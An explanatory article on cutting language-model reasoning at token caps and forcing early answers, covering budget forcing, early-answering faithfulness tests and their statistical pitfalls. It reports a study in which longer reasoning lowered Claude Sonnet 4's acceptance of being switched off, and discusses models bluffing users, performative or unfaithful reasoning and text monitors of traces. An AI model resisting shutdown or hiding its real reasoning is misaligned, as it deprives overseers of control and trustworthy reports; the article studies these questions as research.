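# Cutting model reasoning at a fixed token cap: what truncated traces and forced answers measure

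## Why researchers cut reasoning short

Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer. To cap that reasoning, a researcher sets a limit in tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), stops the reasoning when it reaches the limit, and makes the model answer from what it has written so far. Developers do the same to save money and reduce waiting time. Researchers do it to learn how a model's behavior depends on the amount of reasoning, such as whether it solves more problems, refuses more harmful requests or deceives its user more often with 4,000 tokens of reasoning than with 400.

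### From question to answer

A model's written working is called a reasoning trace, or a chain of thought in older papers. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes a short example about an imaginary people, the Huhulians. 30% of Huhulians own at least one television, 24% of those owners have at least four, and the model has to find the share of all Huhulians who have at least four. In the trace, the model repeats the two percentages, multiplies 0.24 by 0.3 to get 0.072, and ends at choice D, 7.2%. It then gives D as its answer. If researchers cut that trace after its first sentence, the model hasn't done the multiplication yet and has to do it silently or in the answer, or guess.

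That model was a chat assistant, and it wrote out its working because it was prompted to go step by step. A reasoning model needs no such prompt because its developer has trained it to begin each reply with a trace, which can run to thousands of tokens on a hard problem. The model writes the trace in a marked part of the output called the thinking block, closes the block with a special end-of-thinking token, and then writes its answer.

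Reasoning is easy to cap because a language model produces one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it, whoever wrote that text. If a researcher halts generation, inserts the end-of-thinking token and lets the model continue, it will usually start answering. Turning thinking off works the same way in Qwen3, a family of models that Alibaba publishes for anyone to download. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that this setting places an empty thinking block at the start of the reply, and that the models are trained to answer directly after it.

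The natural length of a trace is the number of tokens the model would write if nobody stopped it. It varies between runs on the same question because the model samples its tokens with some randomness, and some traces have no natural end. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) evaluated two small Qwen models and found that a fair number of prompts produced traces that never ended. Without a cap, the models scored near zero because they filled their context with reasoning and gave no answer. The report settled on a limit of 32,000 tokens, which it calls arbitrary.

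### The trouble with comparing long and short traces

The easiest way to study reasoning length is to leave the model alone, record how long each trace runs, and check whether longer traces go with the behavior of interest. Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 factual questions and counts how often it bluffs, meaning it makes up an answer when it should admit ignorance. On 50 questions about well-known facts, the model spends about 300 tokens each and bluffs twice. On 50 questions about obscure facts, it spends about 3,000 tokens each and bluffs 20 times. The bluffing rate is 40% for long traces and 4% for short ones, but the obscurity of the questions could explain this difference by itself, because the model both searches longer and bluffs when it doesn't know the answer. The difference therefore doesn't show that longer reasoning makes the model dishonest. If the researcher had limited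 the model to 300 tokens on the obscure questions, it might still have bluffed 20 times, or even 30.

The same problem occurs in real experiments. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave models trivial counting questions (you have an apple and an orange; how many fruits?) padded with irrelevant mathematical puzzles. As the padding increased, the traces grew longer and accuracy fell, though the correct answer was always two.

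Harder problems don't always produce longer traces. Gema and colleagues cite work in which models write more on simple problems and less on complex ones. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used trace length as a sign of difficulty when choosing training problems, an assumption they state but do not test. Whether harder problems lengthen or shorten traces, the problem influences both trace length and the model's behavior, and only the direction of the error changes.

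### Three ways to vary the length

To measure the effect of reasoning length, researchers have to vary it while keeping the question the same. They use three methods, which differ in what else they keep the same.

With a hard cap, the researcher stops generation at a set number of tokens. This keeps the question, the prompt and every word of the trace up to the cut the same across budgets. *ThinkJev* (2026) explains that the same sampler with the same random seed produces the same opening tokens whatever the limit, so a run with a limit of 512 tokens is the beginning of the run with a limit of 2,048, plus a closing sentence. Researchers can therefore get an answer at every budget from one trace. At each checkpoint, the program copies the model's state, ends the reasoning in the copy, records an answer and lets the original continue. *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a comparison of models that handle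 images and video, does this with one trace of up to 2,048 tokens per question. The cap is hidden from the model, and the budgets differ only in where the cut falls. How the trace ends still varies, because the model ends traces that are shorter than the cap and the researcher ends those that are longer.

Researchers can also ask the model to limit or extend its reasoning instead of cutting it off. They can name a budget in the prompt, tell the model to think hard, or use an effort setting if the developer trained one in, such as the low, medium and high levels of OpenAI's o-series models. The model then ends its own reasoning, but changing the prompt or setting can alter what it writes as well as how much, even on the same question. Models also follow budgets poorly. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 did not adhere to stated budgets of 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, although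 the prompt demanded that it finish within 100 tokens of the figure. Muennighoff and colleagues found that their own model could not count tokens reliably, even after training for it. When they set the budget in steps instead, a higher budget led the model to write more but shorter steps, and the total number of tokens hardly changed.

Sorting groups uncapped runs by length without changing the prompt or how the run ends. Researchers can also hold the question constant by sampling it several times and comparing the shortest run with the longest, as Gema and colleagues did in one arm of their study, with five runs per question. But sorting cannot control what happens during a run, and a trace may be long because the model made an early mistake and had to backtrack.

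Muennighoff and colleagues found that whether accuracy rose or fell with longer reasoning depended on how they controlled the length. They tested a model on AIME24, a set of thirty problems from an American mathematics competition. In one test, they resampled until each run came in under a token limit, then repeated this with higher limits. Accuracy fell as the limit rose, with an average slope against thinking tokens of −35 on their scale. They suspect that short runs tend to be those that were on the right track from the start. When they instead intervened to control the length of each run, accuracy rose with a slope of 15, though that figure also includes runs they had prolonged. Both slopes are rough because they rest on only thirty problems. The tightest resampling limit, 3,500 tokens, also took an average of 655 attempts per sample, so the runs that met it were very unusual.

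Gema and colleagues found a similar pattern on logic-grid puzzles. When they asked for longer reasoning, four of nine models improved and the other five showed no clear trend. When they instead sorted runs by length, all nine models were less accurate on the longer runs. They attribute this to models overthinking more when no reasoning length is requested. The suspicion in *s1* that runs grow longer because they went wrong would explain the result equally well, since ranking runs on the same question by length doesn't remove that effect.

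### What goes in at the cap

The early-answering experiment of 2023 was a forerunner of the hard cap. Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning traces after each sentence to see whether the answer was already settled. Two documents from 2025 then established the forms that token limits usually take.

Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 problems with reasoning traces, and they wanted a simple way to control how long it reasoned. Their technique, budget forcing, can cut a trace short or prolong it. When the trace reaches the token cap, the program appends the end-of-thinking token and, optionally, "Final Answer:", so that the model gives its best answer at that point. To prolong a trace, the program suppresses the end-of-thinking token when the model tries to stop and, optionally, adds "Wait".

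The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a thinking budget that the user sets. When the trace reaches that limit, the software stops it and adds a sentence that cites the user's limited time and continues, "I have to give the solution based on the thinking directly now." The software then adds the tag that closes the thinking block, and the model answers. According to the report, the models were not explicitly trained to do this, and the ability emerged after training on a mix of replies with full traces and with empty thinking blocks.

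These insertions differ in position as well as wording. Under the *s1* rule, the trace breaks off, perhaps in the middle of a sum, and any added words go at the start of the answer. Under the Qwen3 rule, the trace itself ends with a first-person statement of a decision to stop and the reason for it, though the model never made that decision. Everything the model writes next depends on this text, so two runs capped at the same token count may well give different answers.

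Later papers use both forms. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) adapts the *s1* cap and always adds "Final Answer:". *REChart* (2026), a study of models that edit charts by writing code, inserts a message that begins "Time is up" and then closes the reasoning block. The cap is also now a standard feature of vLLM, a program for running open models, and *Mellum2 Technical Report* uses that version. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) could not run their main tests on closed models because the companies' interfaces do not let outsiders intervene in a trace.

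### Less reasoning, or interrupted reasoning

A cap reduces the amount of reasoning, which is what the researcher wants to vary, but it also interrupts unfinished reasoning. The notation of Wu and colleagues helps separate these effects. A model takes a question *q* and produces a trace *r* and an answer *a*. The researcher keeps the part of *r* before a cut point *X*, adds some text *i*, and gets a new answer *a′*. If *a′* differs from *a*, the missing remainder of *r*, the added text *i*, and the fact that the kept part was the start of a longer trace may each be responsible.

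The central question about capping a model's reasoning is whether it shows what the model does with less reasoning or what it does when interrupted. A student given five minutes for an exam question works differently from one who expects an hour and is stopped after five minutes. Similarly, a model on course for a 500-token trace might go straight to an estimate, while the first 500 tokens of a 5,000-token trace may do little more than restate the problem. *s1* uses the cap to set a reasoning budget, while Wu and colleagues treat it as a user interrupting the model, often unpredictably, and measure how well the model can still answer.

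Sometimes a low score under a token cap is mainly due to the interruption itself. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on 1,319 grade-school word problems, with a limit of 256 tokens for the trace and answer combined. The model scored 18.0% with thinking on and 87.5% with it off. A shortage of reasoning cannot explain the lower score, because the model did far better with no trace at all. The score was low because 98.6% of the thinking runs hit the limit. This is an extreme case, because the experimenters searched the cut-off text for a number, whereas *s1* and Qwen3 close the trace and ask for an answer. Closing the trace properly would presumably recover part of the loss.

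A smaller effect appears even when the amount of reasoning is the same. For several models in *S1Arena-MM*, the prompts for thinking on and thinking off differ by a flag or an extra line. When given the thinking-on prompt with an empty trace, these models scored 2.0 to 6.4 points lower on images and video than with thinking off. Neither condition contains any reasoning tokens, so the length of reasoning alone does not determine what a model does at a given budget.

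A study can also end up with only interrupted runs. In the capped part of *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026), no Qwen3 8B trace finished within 2,048 tokens. Every result there is a forced answer, which the experimenters got by closing an unfinished trace, and there are no finished capped runs for comparison. Closing the reasoning block may not even end the reasoning, since Wu and colleagues found models continuing to reason in the answer. To tell the two readings apart, researchers would need something to compare the forced answers with, such as runs that stopped by themselves at a similar length.

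The ambiguity matters most for claims that misbehavior rises or falls with thinking length. Gema and colleagues asked models whether they would accept being switched off. As reasoning grew longer, the share of accepting answers fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4, rose from 72% to 76% for OpenAI's o3, and stayed at about 71% for DeepSeek-R1. The Claude result is easily oversimplified to the claim that more thinking leads to more self-preservation.

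But the budgets in that study were requests, and the experimenters describe no hard cap. For Claude, the system prompt gave a number of tokens, added a phrase such as "think harder" or "ultrathink", and ordered the model to use every token. For the condition without reasoning, the experimenters switched thinking off and told the model not to think. The concern is that an order to reflect at length, rather than any interruption, may itself draw out talk of reluctance. On the counting questions, they also tried telling the models that they need not use the whole budget, and the Claude models' accuracy still fell with length. This suggests the order was not the only cause, at least on that task.

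A hard cap would replace the order with an interruption. At the short end of the curve, the model would answer from an unfinished reflection, perhaps one cut off right after a sentence about limited time. A developer considering limits on reasoning as a safeguard needs to know how the model behaves when it reasons briefly and finishes. A forced answer may show this, or only how the model behaves when cut off.

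## Early answering, the original truncation test

Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning traces in 2023 to test whether people can trust a trace as an explanation of the answer, not to control how long a model reasons. They call a trace faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its answer. A trace can be unfaithful because its reasoning is post-hoc, meaning the model wrote it after the answer was already settled. Their early answering test checks for this by forcing an answer at successive points of one trace and recording when the answer stops changing.

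### A cut after every sentence

The researchers gave a chat assistant with 175 billion parameters questions from eight multiple-choice tests on which they expected step-by-step reasoning to help. AQuA contains algebra word problems, and LogiQA contains logic questions from China's civil service exam. ARC Easy, ARC Challenge and OpenBookQA cover school science, MMLU includes exam questions in 57 subjects, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most likely continuation of a text. The model wrote 100 traces for each question, sampled with enough randomness to make them differ.

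The researchers split each trace into sentences and cut it at every sentence boundary, producing versions that ranged from the empty trace to the full text. After each version they added the same user message, "Given all of the above, what's the single, most likely answer?", and the start of the model's reply, up to the bracket before the letter. Without having the model write any further, they took the probability it gave to each option letter as the next token and checked whether its answer matched the one it gave after the full trace.

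This readout avoids a problem with hard caps, where some runs end by themselves and the researcher ends the others. Every version, including the full trace, ends with the same question in the same words, so the wording of the ending cannot explain differences between points. But the model's choice almost always appears in the last sentences of the full trace, so the model only has to copy a letter that it would have to work out from a shortened trace. Some of the agreement gained at the very end of a trace may come from this copying.

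The traces were also short. They averaged four sentences, and 89% had three to six, so a single cut typically removed about a quarter of the reasoning.

### The area over the curve

The result is a same-answer curve, which plots how often the model's answer matched its full-trace answer against the share of the trace it received. The curve always ends at 100%, because the last point compares the full-trace answer with itself.

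Take an invented test. With an empty trace, the model already gives its eventual answer on 40% of the questions. After a quarter of the trace the figure is 55%, after half it is 70%, after three quarters it is 90%, and with the full trace it is 100%. If we join the points with straight lines, the area under the curve is

0.25 × [(0.40 + 0.55)/2 + (0.55 + 0.70)/2 + (0.70 + 0.90)/2 + (0.90 + 1.00)/2] = 0.7125.

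The area over the curve (AOC) is the rest of the square, 1 − 0.7125 = 0.2875. It is low when the model mostly gives its final answer from the start, and rises as the model needs more of the trace to get there. If no answer changes after it settles, the AOC is roughly the average share of the trace written by that point, about 29% in this example. The AOC would be nearly the same on a very different test, where 71% of answers were settled before the first word and the other 29% were not settled until the last.

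Lanham and colleagues computed the AOC separately for traces of each length and then averaged, giving more weight to the commoner lengths. Their results for the eight tests were:

| Test | AOC | Accuracy without a trace (%) | Accuracy with a trace (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 0.44 | 28 | 43 | +15.32 |
| LogiQA | 0.26 | 42 | 43 | +1.02 |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 68 | 71 | +3.77 |
| HellaSwag | 0.12 | 71 | 66 | −4.69 |
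| TruthfulQA | 0.11 | 59 | 63 | +4.38 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.07 | 82 | 84 | +2.71 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.05 | 88 | 90 | +2.28 |
| ARC Easy | 0.02 | 96 | 96 | +0.77 |

The trace changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on the three science tests. On AQuA, the forced answers rarely matched the final answer until the last two sentences of the trace.

The authors were surprised that the AOC had so little to do with how much the trace improved accuracy. LogiQA has the second-highest AOC, yet its accuracy rose by only one point. Accuracy measures only the net result, so if traces turn as many right answers into wrong ones as the reverse, it stays the same while the AOC rises. HellaSwag shows this more clearly, because its traces influenced the answers but made them worse on balance.

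### Settled early, but not necessarily unfaithful

Lanham and colleagues warn against treating a low AOC as proof that the model's explanations are made up. They write that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, and that reasoning that isn't post-hoc can be unfaithful.

The Huhulian television problem shows how the first can happen. Suppose the researchers cut the trace after the sentence that repeats the two percentages, and the model still answers 7.2%. It may have multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 without writing out the step. If so, the sentence it would have written next describes that calculation correctly. Early answering shows that the model didn't need the written step to reach this answer, but it doesn't show that the description was false.

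Conversely, a trace can have a high AOC but omit the real reason for the answer when something outside the trace steers the reasoning. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) had a simulated user suggest a wrong answer along with the question. Accuracy with ordinary step-by-step traces fell by 21.3 percentage points, yet the researchers never saw a trace mention the suggestion. Such a trace could build toward the user's answer one sentence at a time, and the forced answer might change only near the end, which would produce a high AOC.

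Lanham and colleagues tested two other ways in which a trace could matter without being faithful. A model might use the extra tokens for computation unrelated to their meaning, so the researchers replaced the traces with rows of dots. Accuracy was no better than with no trace. A model might also encode hidden information in its wording, so they had a language model paraphrase the traces. Accuracy stayed about the same on almost all tests. These results make both explanations unlikely for that model on those questions. The researchers add that they could not verify their measures because they had no independent way to observe the model's real reasoning.

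Besides cutting traces, Lanham and colleagues inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model rewrite the rest from there. The AOC was higher for inserted mistakes than for cutting on all eight tests (0.52 against 0.44 on AQuA, and 0.07 against 0.02 on ARC Easy). So on some questions, the model could do without a sentence but still followed it when it was wrong.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues found a much wider gap. They compared ordinary traces with two methods that break a question into subquestions. In one, the model writes and answers the subquestions in a single text. In the other, called factored decomposition, it answers each subquestion in a separate conversation and then sees the collected answers. They measured the area over the curve on a scale of 0 to 100, using the same straight-line calculation as in the invented example, and also counted how often an inserted mistake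 changed the answer. Across 1,200 questions from four tests, the results were:

| Method | Area over the curve (0–100) | Answers changed by a mistake (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trace | 10.8 | 9.6 | 86.0 |
| Subquestions in one text | 11.7 | 28.7 | 85.6 |
| Factored decomposition | 20.5 | 33.6 | 81.8 |

When a model writes its subquestions and answers in a single text, cutting that text short changes the final answer hardly more often than cutting an ordinary trace does. Inserting a mistake changes the final answer three times as often as it does with an ordinary trace. The paper concludes that decomposition makes reasoning more faithful. Both tests support this for factored decomposition, but early answering alone would have missed most of the effect for the single-text version.

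Truncation also understates the value of checking. Suppose a model adds up a column of figures, then adds it again from the bottom and gets the same total. Cutting the trace before the second addition leaves the answer unchanged, so the check looks unnecessary, even though it might have corrected the first total if that had been wrong.

### Easy questions and favourite letters

A same-answer curve also depends on the model's accuracy on the test. On ARC Easy, the model was right 96% of the time both with and without a trace, so both answers were right, and therefore the same, on at least 92% of the questions. If accuracy stayed at 96% at the cuts in between, the AOC could not exceed about 0.08, whether or not the traces were faithful. On AQuA, where accuracy was 28% without a trace and 43% with one, the answer could change on far more of the questions.

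Guessing can raise or lower the curve. Suppose a model has no idea how to solve a four-option question and picks a letter at random at each cut, then answers with the letter stated in the full trace. With cuts at every quarter, its curve would stay at 25% through the three-quarter cut and then jump to 100%, for an AOC of about 0.66. A model that is equally lost but always picks A would have an AOC of zero. Neither model can solve the question, but the first would appear to rely heavily on its reasoning and the second to ignore it.

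Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) found this in practice in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, which examined the part of the 2023 study that compared models from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. To save computation, Lanham and colleagues had used only the left end of the curve for this comparison, comparing the answer after an empty trace with the answer after a full one. On seven of the eight tests, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the largest model did. Lanham and colleagues concluded that only models of a certain capability, and no higher, seem to produce faithful reasoning on a given task.

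Bentham and colleagues repeated the comparison with three families of open models. They called the share of unchanged answers unfaithfulness, as the original measure implies. The smallest model, with 70 million parameters, gave the same answer with and without a trace on 99.6% of AQuA questions, but got only about a quarter of them right. It favoured one answer letter. On TruthfulQA, where the correct option in the file was always A, it scored 100% without reasoning, but only 26% after the researchers shuffled the options. The one-billion-parameter model in the same family was also close to guessing on AQuA, but it kept the same answer on only 6.7% of questions and so scored as far more faithful.

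To correct for this, the researchers showed each model the questions without reasoning in two different option orders, measured how often it picked the same letter both times, and divided its unfaithfulness score by that rate. For a model that almost always picks the same letter, the divisor is close to 1. A model that chooses by content picks the same letter only when its preferred option is in the same position both times, so its divisor is much smaller. After this correction, the weak models' high scores dropped, and unfaithfulness rose with accuracy. The R², the share of variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for, rose from 0.025 to 0.74.

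The link with accuracy remains without the correction. The correction could create part of the link because its divisor shrinks as models get better at the questions, which raises the corrected scores of accurate models. The researchers therefore also tried a version without any division, showing the options in one order with reasoning and in another order without it, so that always choosing the same letter no longer produced agreement. The R² was then 0.862. The overlap between correct answers explains much of the link.

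Bentham and colleagues reproduced the original finding that larger models change their answers less, most clearly in the Llama 2 family, but they reject the idea that a model's explanations automatically become less faithful when it gets more questions right. They compared only empty and full traces, but the same arithmetic applies at every intermediate cut, so an AOC cannot fairly rank models or tests of different difficulty. It is better suited to comparing traces from the same model on the same questions, as Radhakrishnan and colleagues did, and even then differences in accuracy need checking.

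Human judgements of faithfulness give another reason for caution. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, compared automatic measures of faithfulness with human labels on a set of traces. Of the traces labelled unfaithful, 69% ended in a wrong answer. Knowing that an answer was wrong identified unfaithful traces as well as or better than any of the automatic measures, with a score of 0.696 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same-answer measure, by contrast, gives accurate models the worst scores. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because one compares models and the other compares individual traces, but they give little reason to think that the same-answer measure and the human labels capture the same quantity.

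### From four sentences to thousands of tokens

Reasoning models produce much longer traces, in which they often reconsider and recheck their work. Researchers who cut these traces still find that the answer often stops changing early, though how early depends on the question and the model.

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, applied the test to small Qwen3 models. After each sentence of reasoning, they closed the thinking block, added the beginning of an answer and recorded the model's answer. The tasks included multiple-choice questions, mathematical questions, choosing a software tool and writing a search query. For Qwen3-4B, averaged over all their datasets, the forced answer changed at some point in only 32% of queries. On average, the model wrote another 760 tokens of reasoning after the last change.

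Both figures need careful interpretation. Under the authors' formula, a trace whose answer never changes counts as post-decision reasoning from its first token. The 760-token average therefore presumably combines whole traces of this kind with the ends of traces in which the answer did change. It also covers very different tasks: the answer almost never changed in tool selection, but changed at least once in about half of the multiple-choice questions. Nobody can identify the last change when it happens, because the model might change its answer again. The authors also tested early-stopping rules that don't rely on hindsight, which saved about 500 tokens per query and lowered accuracy by 2%.

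In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared early answering with two other ways of predicting a model's final choice, using DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. To force an early answer, they closed the thinking block, opened an answer field and compared the probabilities of the four answer letters. They also trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the final answer from the model's internal activations without stopping the reasoning. For the third method, they gave the partial trace to another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked it which answer, if any, the text was leading to.

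On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final choice well from the start, while the text monitor did so only later. One question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe predicted option B with more than 90% confidence before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times. The paper calls such reasoning performative. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

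To measure this, the researchers compared how steeply the forced answers and the monitor improved over the trace. For DeepSeek-R1, the average gap between the two slopes was 0.505 on MMLU and 0.010 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the gap differed much less between the benchmarks, at 0.334 and 0.185. The monitor's rules probably widened the gap on easy questions. It had to treat discussion of an option as neutral and answer "N/A" unless the text showed a clear direction, whereas a forced answer has to be one of the four letters. So the monitor could abstain on a trace that leaned slightly towards B while the forced answer counted as a correct prediction.

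The contrast between MMLU and GPQA-Diamond is what we would expect from the accuracy critique, because the trace has little left to change when a model already knows the answer. Researchers can remove that effect by leaving out the questions that a model gets right without reasoning. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, did this with three models on mathematics, logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond, keeping only traces that raised the probability of the correct answer by at least 0.5. They still found long stretches of reasoning after the answer had settled.

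They forced an answer after every sentence and recorded the model's confidence, the probability it assigned to its preferred answer. They called the sentence with the largest jump in confidence the commitment boundary. In 3,119 traces from GPT-OSS 20B, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the size of the next largest, so confidence tended to rise in one step rather than gradually. The boundary came after 13% to 23% of the tokens for a Gemma model and after 43% to 68% for GPT-OSS 20B, depending on the test. Because of how they chose the traces, these figures cover only reasoning that turned a wrong answer into a right one, and exclude traces in which the model abandoned a correct answer.

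The paper describes the part of a trace after the boundary as epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the answer without influencing it. The test used a set of competition mathematics problems and changed some of the numbers in each trace. Altering 20% of the numbers after the boundary left 95% of answers unchanged. Stopping the trace at the boundary and altering 20% of the numbers before it left only 61% unchanged. With half of the numbers altered, the figures were 72% and 27%.

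The part before the boundary clearly matters more, but heavily altering the numbers after it still changed 28% of the answers, so the later part also affects the answer. The comparison is uneven, because errors after the boundary left an intact solution in the context, while errors before it left no clean copy. The later sentences seem to act as checks that usually confirm the result but can overturn it if they contain errors.

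### Whether the answer was there before the question

All of these studies treat a forced answer as a sign of what the model would have said anyway, but the model gives that answer only because it is prompted to. With four options, one letter nearly always has the highest probability, even if the split is 26%, 25%, 25% and 24%. The original readout can't record how close the split was, so a near-random choice counts as much as a confident one on the same-answer curve.

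Scoring by probability keeps that difference. Instead of asking whether the answer matches, the researcher tracks the probability of the final answer, *a*, as the trace grows. On a logarithmic scale, the contribution of sentence *i* is

log p(*a* | question, first *i* sentences) − log p(*a* | question, first *i* − 1 sentences).

These contributions add up to the total difference between the full and the empty trace. Suppose the model gives option D a probability of 0.40 with no trace and 0.99 with the full one, and D leads throughout. The AOC is zero, as if the reasoning had no effect, but the log-probability of D rises by 0.91 (in natural logarithms). But on a log scale, a rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 counts as much as a rise from 0.01 to 1, even though the first leaves the answer very unlikely. Scalena and colleagues avoid this problem by using ordinary probabilities, whose changes also add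 up across sentences.

Evidence suggests that reasoning often works by raising confidence in an answer that already leads. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) examined forced answers to forecasting questions and found them spread across several candidates. For two thirds of the questions, the model's own reasoning then concentrated probability on the leading candidate. Judged by a same-answer curve, many of these cases would count as post-hoc. But in a forecast, the difference between 40% and 90% confidence may matter as much as which outcome ranks first.

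Some changes in forced answers are also hard to interpret as real revisions. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, Datta and colleagues counted about three brief reversals per trace, in which the answer changed for up to three sentences and then changed back. For multiple-choice questions they took the most probable option, so random sampling cannot be the cause there. They treat the reversals as noise and count a new answer only once it has lasted for several sentences. That seems reasonable for estimating when an answer settles, but a single forced answer may still reflect little more than the sentence just before the cut.

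Scalena and colleagues found longer-lived intermediate answers, which they interpret as real hypotheses that the model later revises. When GPT-OSS 20B attempted the same mathematics problem twice, the two traces shared most of these answers, with a typical overlap of 0.71, where 1 means identical sets. Random noise would not produce that much overlap. However, a model that has just computed a subtotal may give it when made to complete the words "the final answer is", even if its reasoning never treated the subtotal as the answer. Most solutions to a problem pass through the same subtotals, so these would also recur across traces.

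The probes in *Reasoning Theater* help here because they do not interrupt the model. For the full DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, probes and forced answers both predicted the final choice early, and where they disagreed near the start of a trace, the forced answer was more often right. This is good evidence that the cut did not create the answer in those cases, but it does not prove that the model had decided, because the probe shows only that the activations contain enough information to predict the choice.

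Forced answers and the probe gave different results for smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version, forced answers predicted the final answer far less accurately than the probe did throughout the trace. Boppana and colleagues suspect that the sudden end of thinking leaves a small model with text unlike anything it would write itself. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the trace, when the model should have been closer to its conclusion. The researchers suggest that these models rely too heavily on whatever calculation is under way and produce a plausible answer from it. Early answering would treat the mismatch as a sign that the answer settled late and give the trace a high AOC, so confusion caused by the cut would be mistaken for reliance on the reasoning.

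## Setting the cap: where to cut and which runs it reaches

A hard cap applies one token limit to many traces, whereas early answering cuts one trace at many points. Some runs end before the cap and others reach it, so the result depends on how the researcher sets the cap and how long the model would have reasoned without it.

### What the limit counts

The simplest cap covers the reasoning and the answer together, as in *The Coupling Tax*. If the reasoning uses every token, the model never starts its answer, so a low score may reflect either too little reasoning or no room to answer. Capping only the reasoning leaves room for an answer, but the researcher then has to force the model to give one.

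A shared limit also affects thinking and non-thinking runs very differently. In one test, Qwen3-8B had 512 tokens for each problem in GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems from the 256-token test. With thinking off, the model finished 99.7% of its replies and used 152 tokens on average. With thinking on, it finished 37.4%. The comparison is fair for a company that pays by the token and has to choose a mode, which is the choice the paper examines. But it is a poor way to find out whether reasoning helps the model, because the limit cuts off most of the thinking runs.

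### Tokens, fractions and sentences

A fixed token count gives every question the same maximum amount of reasoning, and developers can enforce it while the model is running. But 512 tokens may cover all of an easy problem and only the opening of a hard one. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems graded from level 1 to level 5. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, Qwen3-8B solved 81.4% of the level 1 problems and 21.6% of those at level 5. The researchers attribute the decline to longer traces on harder problems. Some of it must also come from the difficulty itself, because the model would get more of the hard problems wrong even with unlimited tokens.

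Wu and colleagues mainly cut traces at fractions of their length instead of at a fixed token count. They let the model finish each trace, measured it, and cut it at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. They chose fractions because trace lengths vary so much between models and questions that a fixed count is hard to compare. A fraction stops every trace at a similar stage, but it leaves more tokens in longer traces. A cut at 30% leaves 150 tokens of a 500-token trace and 3,000 tokens of a 10,000-token trace. If harder questions produce longer traces, they also keep more reasoning at each cut, so plotting accuracy against the fraction does not show the effect of a token budget.

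Cutting at a fraction of the trace's length also makes the cut depend on what the model would have written later. Suppose two runs share their first 300 tokens, but one ends at 600 and the other at 3,000. A 50% rule stops the first run at token 300 and lets the second continue to token 1,500. Nobody could apply this rule to a live model, because the total length is unknown until the trace ends. The rule also interrupts every run, leaving no finished runs for comparison.

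Lanham and colleagues cut traces at sentence boundaries, which avoids stopping in the middle of a calculation. In the Huhulian television problem, a token cap could fall right after "0.24 × 0.3 =", where the natural next text is a product rather than an answer choice. But sentences differ in length, and traces full of equations or code do not divide neatly into sentences. A researcher who wants a token budget without interrupted calculations can cut at the last complete sentence before the limit and accept slightly unequal budgets.

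The choice of where to cut made little difference to Wu and colleagues' general results, which showed consistent trends when they repeated their tests with sentence boundaries and absolute token counts. Those tests covered mathematics and programming, where a trace usually leads to one checkable result. When a model is reasoning about whether to refuse a request, the outcome may depend on a single sentence, so the exact position of the cut could matter more.

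### Hidden and announced caps

With a hidden cap, the model writes as it would without a limit until it is cut off. An announced cap can change the trace from the first token, because the model may plan a shorter solution, skip checks or rush. This can also change the trace's natural length, so fewer runs may reach the cap. If a model performs better with an announced limit of 500 tokens than with a hidden one, the gain could come from the different reasoning, the change in the number of interruptions, or both, and only further experiments can separate these effects.

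The standard Qwen3 procedure is in between. It tells the model about the limit only at the cut, by inserting a sentence about limited time.

A model that isn't told the current cap may still have learned during training to keep its traces within a certain length. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding model trained for the software company JetBrains with rewards for correct replies. The team gradually lowered the reward for replies that came close to the length limit and excluded replies that exceeded it from the training signal. For the reasoning version, the limit was 40,960 tokens for the prompt and reply together. The length of such a model's traces without a cap partly reflects that earlier limit.

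### Fresh runs and replays

To test several caps, a researcher can generate a fresh run for each one or store one full trace and cut it at each limit. Fresh runs match deployment, but some of the difference in results between caps then comes from random variation between traces.

This noise can be large even when the model always picks its most probable token. In *The Coupling Tax*, Qwen3-8B attempted the same 200 competition problems twice with thinking turned off and a limit of 1,024 tokens. It scored 69.5% in one run and 60.0% in the other. The authors attribute the gap to rounding differences between computers. But of the 29 problems that only one run got right, the higher-scoring run got 24. Rounding errors should favour each run about equally, so some other difference in the set-up probably contributed.

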